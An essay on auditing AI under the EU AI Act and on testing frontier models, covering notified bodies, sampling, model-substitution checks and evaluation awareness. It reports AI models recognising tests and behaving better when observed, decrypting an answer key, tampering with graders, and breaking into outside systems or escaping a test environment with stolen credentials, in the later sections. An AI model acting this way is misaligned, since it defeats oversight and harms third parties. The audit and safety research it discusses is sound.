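The rules for the sensitive areas were due to apply in August 2026, and those for products a year later. Lawmakers postponed both, partly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act should therefore take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Even then, a system already on the market generally stays outside the high-risk rules until its provider significantly changes the design. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

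In November 2025 the Commission listed delays in designating notified bodies among the AI Act's problems, in a proposal published by the Council of the European Union. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were also behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. Each designation covers only certain kinds of AI. To assess software that reads X-rays, for example, a body would apply for designation under one code for medical devices and another for machine learning on images.

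As a stopgap, notified bodies for medical devices and other regulated products may assess the AI in those products, provided that certain aspects of their independence and competence have already been checked. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products apply. But the article sets a deadline only for the application, so a body that has applied may be able to continue while it waits. The Commission should settle this well before August 2028, or makers won't know whether their notified body may certify their AI.

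### The assessment, step by step

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page reproduces the Act's description of the notified body's work. The provider applies to a body of its choice and declares that it has not made the same application to another. It submits the documents for its quality management system, a list of the AI systems they cover, and the technical documentation for each. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must tell the body about any planned change to the quality management system or the list.

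The notified body then examines the file for the individual AI system. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the provider's training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. It can ask for more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, whereas TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to test PIP's implants.

A notified body may access the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers set during training), only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and explained why it needs the access. This protects trade secrets, but it prevents the body from routinely examining the model to confirm that it is the one in the file. The body can still run the finished system on test cases, which does not require access to the parameters.

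If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate. If the training data fall short, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment.

The notified body then carries out "periodic audits" to check that the provider still follows its quality system. It can enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its AI, and may test the certified systems again. The annex sets no frequency or minimum length for these audits and gives no criteria for when to test.

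### How the procedure compares with the four safeguards

Annex VII neither requires nor forbids surprise visits. A notified body could make them if its contract gave it access without notice, as the Commission recommended for medical devices in 2013. But with no compulsory minimum, a strict body would again risk losing clients to one that always announced its visits.

There is no rotation rule either. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors and to take out liability insurance, and it bans consultancy work that could conflict with their independence. It does not limit how long a body or its lead assessor may work with one provider, or how much of the body's income may come from one client.

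For a few systems, the 2026 amendments reduce this dependence in another way. The Commission's AI Office now supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, as well as certain AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks). If such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. The notified body therefore has less reason to please the provider, although the provider still pays it directly, as listed companies in South Korea pay auditors designated by the regulator. This will mainly affect biometric systems, since most other AI under the Office's supervision doesn't need a notified body.

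A notified body may test certified systems during its audits, but it does not have to select versions or test cases at random. Independent experts also do not have to review its assessment before it issues the certificate.

The Commission can update Annex VII without new legislation, but only in light of technical progress. A sampling method for software might qualify, while a time limit for assessors probably would not. A standard could fill some of the gaps sooner. According to VDE, a German technical association, the draft standard prEN 18285 will describe the phases of an assessment and the evidence needed for each requirement. The standard could also set a minimum number of unannounced audits.

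### What public authorities can do

Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products on the market, have much stronger powers. Under Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law, they can inspect without notice, enter business premises, and buy products under a false identity and take them apart. The European Commission's *Article 74* applies these powers to AI systems and allows authorities to inspect and take samples remotely. Authorities also get full access to documentation and training data, but can see the source code only if other checks have proved insufficient.

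Undercover purchases could work well for AI. With a clinic's help, officials could subscribe to diagnostic software as ordinary customers and send it images with known diagnoses. If its results were much worse than those recorded in its file, the provider might be supplying a different version from the certified one. The provider can't prepare a special version for the regulator if it doesn't know which customer that is, though some models may detect that they are being tested.

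The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and can call on the police if a company obstructs them. A company that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. A private notified body that is refused entry can only suspend its work or withdraw the certificate. But the Office's right to enter covers only premises in the EU, so it would have to rely on remote inspection if a provider's engineers all worked in California.

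Neither law requires authorities to use these powers a minimum number of times, whereas EU car rules set a minimum number of tests. Each member state must draw up a market surveillance strategy at least every four years and can include minimum levels of control for products that often break the rules. Those minimum levels won't help much at first, because nobody will know how often AI systems break the rules until authorities have inspected a random sample. The inspections also cost public money, since authorities can reclaim their costs from a company only if it has broken the rules. An authority without its own specialists may be able to use the EU testing centres provided for in the European Commission's *Article 84*.

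### AI in medical devices

A medical AI system normally gets one assessment, in which the notified body checks it against both device law and the AI Act. The original AI Act required the notified body to apply the Annex VII rules on access to data, further tests, access to the model and retraining. The July 2026 amendments also require it to assess the quality system under the AI Act and carry out the periodic audits, with the option of extra tests.

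None of this adds unannounced audits. The AI Act lets notified bodies announce every periodic audit, so if the device reform ends routine unannounced audits, a software maker with a clean record could expect no surprise visits.

The device reform, which is still unfinished, could have an even larger effect by removing medical devices from most of the AI Act. Annex VII would then no longer apply to medical AI, and its makers would face only the checks in device law. In July 2026 lawmakers removed machinery from most of the Act and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, but they left medical devices under the Act.

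By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that makers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. This may reduce the number of checks notified bodies have to make, although the Commission is not allowed to lower the overall level of protection. Notified bodies may also be able to apply for designation under the AI Act and device law at the same time, if device law provides for it. That would ease the shortage of assessors more directly than reducing the number of checks.

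### A diagnostic AI with a new version every month

Suppose a medium-sized company sells software that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays. Two hundred hospitals send images to the company's servers, and the company retrains the software every month on new images. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that continues to learn after sale don't count as substantial if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

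The company therefore files a plan that specifies which data it may add, what it may not change and which tests every version must pass. In five years it releases 60 versions, but the notified body may have examined only the first, so the body has to find out whether the company follows the certified plan.

If the company launches before 2 August 2028, it may not need to comply with the AI Act for some time. The regulation does not settle whether many small rounds of retraining eventually add up to a significant change in design.

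The safeguards below are an original, hypothetical design that neither the AI Act nor device law prescribes. The cost of the surprise audit is based on the Commission's estimate for device makers. The other figures assume €1,500 per day of work and €50 per X-ray.

| Safeguard | What happens | How often | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audit | Two auditors, one a data specialist, spend two days on site | One-in-three chance each year | €16,300 |
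| Random draw | The notified body tests four of the year's 12 versions on 600 X-rays | Every year | €30,000 |
| New lead assessor | A colleague takes over and spends ten days learning about the product | Every five years | €3,000 |
| Expert referral | Three outside experts spend five days each on the notified body's assessment | Once in five years | €4,500 |

The total is about €54,000 a year, over 40 per cent more than a medium-sized device maker pays for its yearly surveillance audit. More than half of this pays for the X-rays. If five makers of similar software shared the X-rays, each would pay €6,000 for them and about €30,000 in total.

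In a surprise audit, the auditors should first check which version of the software is in use, because the company could replace it within minutes, much faster than the breast implant maker PIP could have removed its containers of industrial oil. To do this, they ask three randomly chosen hospitals to send the same images to the software, run those images on site through the certified or latest approved version, and compare the results.

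To make this comparison reliable, the company should send the notified body a hash of each version on the day of release. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so the company can't rewrite an old version without the auditors noticing.

Next, the auditors pick two versions at random and check the training records for each. They compare the number of images in the records with the number that hospitals supplied, much as TÜV Rheinland could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its output. If the records list 40,000 new images but the hospitals supplied only 25,000, the company has to explain where the other 15,000 came from. The auditors also check whether each version passed its tests before release, and whether the company repeated a failed test until it got the result it wanted.

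Logs from the hospitals should show which version handled each image. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control, so older logs may be gone by the time of a surprise visit. The contract should require the company to keep them for five years.

The most likely reason for the audit to fail is that the auditors depend on the company's engineers to find the records. An engineer could show them a tidied copy or claim that the only colleague with access is on holiday. The notified body can ask for its own read-only account, but logging in just before a visit would warn the company. The notified body should therefore log in regularly, so that the company can't tell from a login that a visit is coming.

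Hospitals supply 300 X-rays drawn at random from patients who turned out to have lung cancer and 300 from patients who did not. The two groups are drawn separately because, if one in a hundred chest X-rays showed cancer, the hospitals would need 30,000 images to find 300 cancers. If the software detects 90 per cent of cancers, a test on 300 cancers will usually give a result within about 3.4 percentage points of that.

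The X-rays must be newer than the latest version in the test, so that the software can't have trained on them. Doctors may need months to confirm who had cancer, so the company may have replaced a faulty version before the notified body finds the fault. The test can still show whether the company's own checks work.

The notified body names the four versions only on the day of the test, so the company has to keep all 12 in working order. If one version is faulty, the chance of drawing it is one in three. If a fault enters in July and remains until December, the chance of drawing at least one of the six affected versions is 97 per cent. Once the X-rays are ready, running the other eight versions should take little extra work, so a notified body that can automate the test should run all 12.

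The weak point is that the company controls the servers, so it could recognise the test images and send them to a better version of the model, much as the diesel cars switched to a cleaner mode during tests. Hospitals can guard against this for the current version by hiding test images among ordinary ones. Older versions no longer serve patients, so the notified body would have to run them on its own computers. That requires a copy of the model, and because Annex VII allows this only as a last resort, the contract would have to provide for one.

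The evidence for changing the lead assessor is mixed, but the change is cheap. Replacing the whole notified body would be risky while countries are still designating notified bodies, because the company might not find another with the right codes. The new lead assessor should fully re-examine at least one of the predecessor's decisions, preferably the approval of the update plan.

The likely problem is a shortage of people who understand both X-ray diagnosis and machine learning. A notified body with only two such assessors would alternate between them, and neither would have much reason to criticise the other. It could borrow an assessor from another body for the re-examination if the company agreed to share its confidential data.

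The EU's routine expert consultation does not cover this software, however new it is. In this design, the notified body would send its assessment to outside experts if no certified product did the same task, or if the company wanted the software's decisions on images that doctors now read to stand without a doctor's review.

The experts would review the company's update plan rather than each monthly update, and would look at the plan again only if the company wanted to change it substantially. If they reviewed every update and an opinion took 60 days, as in the existing procedure, they would still be reading about January's version when the company released March's.

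The most likely failure is that a case is never referred to the experts, because the company and its notified body would both save time by treating the product as familiar. A public authority should therefore check a random sample of the cases that notified bodies did not refer. The authority should also appoint the experts, which would probably require new legislation. A notified body could hire experts without new legislation, but it would then be choosing and paying its own reviewers.

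## Random testing when the product is an AI model

A factory can fill one batch of breast implants with medical gel and the next with industrial oil, so it matters which implants a laboratory tests. An AI model is a file of numbers that a company can copy exactly, so testing 1,000 copies once each reveals no more than testing one copy 1,000 times. An auditor therefore has to sample something other than copies of the model.

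### What an auditor should draw from

A model's behaviour depends on what people ask it and on everything the company has built around it.

| What varies | Examples | What a narrow sample could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A short question, or a long conversation with attached files | Faults that appear only late in a conversation |
| Version | January's release or February's | Faults that the latest training introduced |
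| Settings | Standing instructions, or the time allowed for reasoning | Faults that appear only under one customer's instructions |
| Surrounding software | Filters, search tools, access to a user's files | Harm that the model can do only through a tool |
| Date | Before or after the company changes a filter | Faults that began after the test |

The answer can vary even when all of these stay the same, because most services choose each word partly at random.

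The unit to sample is therefore a single use, meaning one input sent to a particular version of the model, with particular settings and software, on a particular date. The population is every use in a stated period, for example all the questions that patients sent to a health chatbot in March. If the company keeps a log, the auditor can draw entries at random and rerun each one under its original conditions. A product that isn't on sale yet has no log, so the auditor has to use one from a trial or a similar product, and people may use the new product differently.

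A purely random draw contains few of the uses that matter most. If one question in 1,000 is about a drug dose, 30,000 draws will include only about 30 such questions. The auditor should sample these uses separately, as with the X-rays that showed cancer, and report their failure rate on its own. A random draw also can't show how well a model resists attack, because an attacker keeps trying until something works.

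### A failure once in 10,000 uses

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses. By the detection formula, an auditor needs 29,956 random trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. With 1,000 trials, the chance is under 10 per cent. At this rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would give 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

Because the copies are identical, the auditor can run many trials at once, which helps with long tasks. In some cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic examined in 2026, a single run took between 10 and 34 hours. One copy would need about 34 years to complete 30,000 runs of ten hours, but 1,000 copies would finish in under two weeks, for much the same computing bill.

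Someone also has to grade the 30,000 answers, and testers usually use another model for this. In the example, about three of the answers are dangerous. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 raises about 30 false alarms, which people can check in a day. But if the grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the test needs twice as many trials, as it would with a weak laboratory test. The auditor should therefore prefer a grader that is too strict to one that is too lenient.

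A test of 3,000 rewordings of each of ten questions is mostly evidence about those ten questions, like 30,000 implants from ten batches.

### Whether users get the model that the auditor tested

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But the version on the leaderboard was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the public could not download it. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked around 32nd.

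LMArena's voters were judging the wrong sample, which Meta had chosen, much as PIP could choose which implants to send to the French agency. Secret test questions would not have prevented this, since the voters already wrote their own. Meta labeled the version as experimental in its announcement, so its conduct was less serious than PIP's fraud, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have been misled. LMArena could have avoided the problem by running the public file itself.

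If a developer tests several variants of a model and selects the one with the best score, that score can mislead even when the variants are equally good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants have scores with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. A leaderboard can prevent this by publishing every score or by testing the chosen variant again.

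Testers sometimes have good reason to examine a version that users never get. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. It received versions with the full production safeguards, a version without the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology, and a version with no biological safeguards. This let it measure how much each layer of protection contributed.

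SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the version without the filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, while the versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of the requests. SecureBio got the updated versions on 6 November, eleven days before the release. A report on "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have given nearly opposite results depending on the configuration and the week, so a careful report has to identify each version it covers.

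Auditors may also receive the final version too late to test it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. An auditor in this position should state that its result applies only to the configuration it tested, and repeat the main tests after release.

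### What comparing outputs can establish

An auditor can look for substitution without inspecting the model's internals. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a company's service and to a trusted copy of the model. They collect several answers from each and measure how similar the answers are within and between the two groups. They then randomly reassign the answers to the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the differences from these random groupings, the service is probably not running the same model in the same way.

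With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting the model changes that researchers tried. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published files. A service may have compressed the model to save money, used other settings or made a programming error, so a difference doesn't prove fraud. Customers may still care, because a safety test of the original model does not necessarily apply to an altered one.

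Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. It can rule out a large change on the tested prompts, but not a small change or one that affects only other topics. If the service sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it as when every request goes there. The comparison also fails if the service recognises the auditor's prompts and sends only those to the genuine model.

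The test also needs a trusted copy for comparison. For a closed model, the auditor can save the answers from the original audit and compare them with later ones. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the company had replaced the model, edited its standing instructions or added a filter.

Some services also reveal the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. These are harder to imitate than a few sentences of text, so they make a stronger check. But many services hide them, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The same model can also give slightly different values on different hardware.

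An auditor with access to a model's weights (its parameters) can run its own copy and compare hashes to confirm that two files are identical. Neither check shows which file the company used to answer a particular customer. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that certifies which program it is running. The company would have to certify the filters and standing instructions too, since these are not part of the weights.

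### Models that recognise a test

Giving no notice of a test can keep a factory from preparing for it, but an AI model may still recognise the test from its contents. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. Engineers had to write software for the diesel cars to detect the official test, but a model can acquire this ability without anyone intending it.

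*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was one of the first broad measurements of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. Models judged whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83 per cent of the time. A group of people scored 0.92. Both the model and the people did better with transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, than with ordinary chats.

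The models had to answer a direct question, so the study shows that they could recognise tests, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether it changes their behaviour. In September 2025 Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document that accompanies a new model, that in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, the model remarked that the situation looked like a test. It probably recognised tests more often than that, because a model doesn't write down everything that influences its answer.

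In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its users' or developers' wishes. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But they also found causal evidence that a model acts covertly less often when its reasoning treats the situation as a test, so part of the improvement may disappear outside testing.

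By 2026, models recognized tests often enough to make some of them uninformative. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. According to Anthropic's system card, the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. In March, Anthropic reported two cases in which Opus 4.6, while working on a public set of 1,266 research questions, guessed that it was in a test, identified which one, and decrypted the answer key.

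Developers now routinely look for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how testers will judge it, during both evaluations and training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports that agents explicitly reason about fooling the grader.

Evaluation awareness increases the number of trials an auditor needs. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 real uses, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. It then fails only once in 100,000 trials, so the auditor needs about 300,000 trials instead of 30,000. If it recognises every test, no number of trials will reveal the failure. These figures may be too optimistic, because tests for the most dangerous behaviour often use unusual situations that are easy to recognise.

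### Models that mistook reality for a test

A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

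Anthropic at first thought the models had simply believed what they had been told. On 9 September it published a longer assessment, in which it added a fourth incident, withdrew that explanation and described the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing the task.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from that run to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1 per cent as real, treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent. Some of this gap probably arose because the researchers asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked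 the model during the run, but the result does show that the model could recognise the evidence.

The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, changing the evidence it saw. With stronger signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, as before. It stopped using its original route only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

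Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In both cases, calling the situation an exercise seems to have made harmful actions look acceptable. Telling models that nothing is real may therefore make them less careful, as well as making the test easy to recognise.

Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a true simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Their 30 per cent is therefore hard to interpret, because they might have stopped if the target had been real.

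A better measure is how much behaviour changes between two versions of the same task, one with signs of a test and one with signs of reality. If the model behaves well in both, the auditor has less reason to worry about whether it recognises the test. If it behaves well only when there are signs of a test, the auditor can't trust its good test results. Consistency alone is not enough, because Mythos 5 behaved about as badly with strong signs of reality as with weak ones.

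### Hidden tests and tests from real use

The simplest remedy is to keep the test questions secret. A developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, and the model can't look up the answers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, administers its AILuminate safety test privately and holds sets of prompts in reserve to replace used ones. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the outside evaluator's prompts. Without such an arrangement, the developer may be able to read the questions in its logs after the first test.

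A model may recognise a secret question as a test. For example, it may never have seen a particular puzzle about an unattended password but still recognise the type. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) stresses that a safety claim is only as reliable as the test behind it, and that good tests are hard to build.

Tests drawn from real use avoid much of this problem. The tester takes a real conversation, removes personal details and replaces the old model's last answer with one from the new model. The user never sees the new answer, so a bad one does no harm. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described using this method to detect a fault that testers might never have thought of if they had invented the questions themselves. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search for information.

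For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applied a similar idea to agents by simulating deployment with traffic from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Agents are harder to test this way because a new model may take a step that the old one did not, and the tester must then simulate the computer's response. Internal traffic may also contain few of the tasks that outside customers set. An auditor would prefer a random sample of all customers' traffic, but many customers have not agreed to let an auditor read their files.

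Severe failures are also rare in real use. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents across six runs. If each run is one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. A 95 per cent chance would have required a sample of about 55,000.

Anthropic used AI to search the records instead, but its first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further incidents as severe. An auditor could test such a search by secretly adding a few hundred transcripts with known violations and counting how many the search finds. Estimating the miss rate this way would take much less work than reading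 tens of thousands of ordinary transcripts. The added transcripts should include some in which the model generates repeated claims that everything is simulated, because such claims misled one of the monitoring systems Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 incident.

### Testing models that are already on sale

Anyone who can buy access to a model can test the product that customers receive. On 1 December 2026, the research company Artificial Analysis launched an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, according to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026). Others can easily repeat public tests, but developers can also prepare for them.

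The security company Gray Swan launched a broader tracker the same day. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on 78 models, with results from 17 sets of tests. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One set measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. This set uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

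OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The gap between the best and the worst is far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

Repeating a scenario makes the result for that scenario more precise, but the test still has only 25 scenarios. If these were a random sample, a model that never cheated in any of them might still cheat in up to about 11 per cent of all scenarios of this kind. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random, so the test is good for comparing models but can't show how often an agent would cheat when working for a particular customer.

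The tracker also shows why attacks need a separate measure. Given 15 attempts, attackers who hid instructions in material that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was processing succeeded at least once 94.3 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent, each had only about a 17 per cent chance of success. A customer who saw only the single-attempt figure would greatly underestimate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying.

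Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a good reason for another group to repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' readings in Gujarat. The ties don't show that the results favour anyone, and Nvidia's model did badly even though Nvidia is helping Gray Swan develop further tests.

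Gray Swan states on the tracker's front page that it tests each new release, but doesn't say there whether it buys access like any other customer or gets it from the developers. If developers provide access, Gray Swan could guard against being given a special version as undercover officials would, by running part of each test through ordinary accounts under other names and comparing the answers. If a model's weights are public, Gray Swan can download them.

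Outside tests of this kind come too late to stop a dangerous release. They also miss models that a company uses only internally, which auditors can't test unless the developer gives them access.

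## Applying the safeguards to auditors of frontier AI developers

A frontier developer can release a model without an auditor, unlike PIP, which needed a certifier to sell its implants. A developer that wants an audit usually decides which organisation to invite, for how long and with what access.

### Who checks the developers now

Most outside assessors are small organisations that specialise in a few risks. Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit, tests models and reviews developers' own risk reports. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. At the start of 2026 the field probably had a few hundred full-time staff. METR had at most about 50 and Apollo about 20.

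Assessors usually work under confidential contracts that they negotiate separately with each developer. They rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and most can only send it prompts and read its answers. Few see its internals, its training data or the company's internal documents. Philanthropists pay for some of this work and developers pay for the rest. Even an assessor that takes no money from a developer needs that developer's permission to test its next unreleased model.

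METR examined the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. In another review, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document so that it could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to comply. A developer that signs it agrees to have independent outside evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators should get enough time (the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases) and suitable access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

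The code does not require an outside evaluator if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that meets the code's conditions, or if the developer searched early and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as an early search. A developer that uses this second exception only has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few evaluators are available, so the second exception could apply often, and a developer that offered poor terms might benefit from getting no applicants.

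After release, the developer must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided they follow rules such as not misusing customers' data. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to the same site. At the start of 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the outside testing of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies, with the code's terms.

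Testing a model also covers much less than auditing its developer. The code does not require outside evaluators to check whether the company followed its own release rules or how its staff use unreleased models. It calls for outside security reviews only where the company lacks the expertise to do them itself.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 with similar duties. Neither state requires an outside audit, so both depend mainly on what developers and their employees report.

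### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a much more demanding system based on eight principles. An audit should cover misuse, unintended behaviour, security and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and it should examine the whole company. Auditors should be independent and expert, have deep but secure access, and use rigorous methods. They should report their results clearly, state how confident they are, and update their conclusions as the company changes.

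Brundage and colleagues want audits of whole companies because a correct finding about one model can mislead. An auditor might find a public chatbot safe while employees use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The chatbot might also become dangerous if the company connects it to new tools or relaxes a filter the day after the audit. Even if the public service is secure, a thief might be able to copy the model's weights from a badly protected research server.

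The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length of the audit | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records and staff from several departments | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
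| 3 | Several years | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible, but thought both might be ready during 2027 if developers and governments invested quickly.

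The levels would make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as a full audit. But an auditor at level 1 or 2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a developer that deceived its auditor as PIP did could pass at either level.

The proposal also has rules on independence. A lead auditor may not own shares in the developer, and payment may not depend on the findings. Auditors must keep their audit work separate from consulting, and people who move between a developer and its auditor should observe a cooling-off period. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator as possible sources of funding, but do not choose one.

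### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides' accounts. Korbak said the company had told him, without giving details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. According to their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing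 it. The three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had mishandled.

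Without that detail, outsiders can't judge which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who passes on secrets without permission, even to an auditor. But OpenAI invited the auditor, wrote the policies, announced the result of the investigation and decided the penalty. Even if the policies, the result and the penalty were all right, other employees may now tell METR less, and METR can't measure what they leave out.

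The code of practice would not clearly have protected Korbak. It forbids retaliation against outside evaluators, and its signs of a healthy safety culture include a company not punishing people who inform public authorities about systemic risks. Neither clause mentions employees who talk to evaluators.

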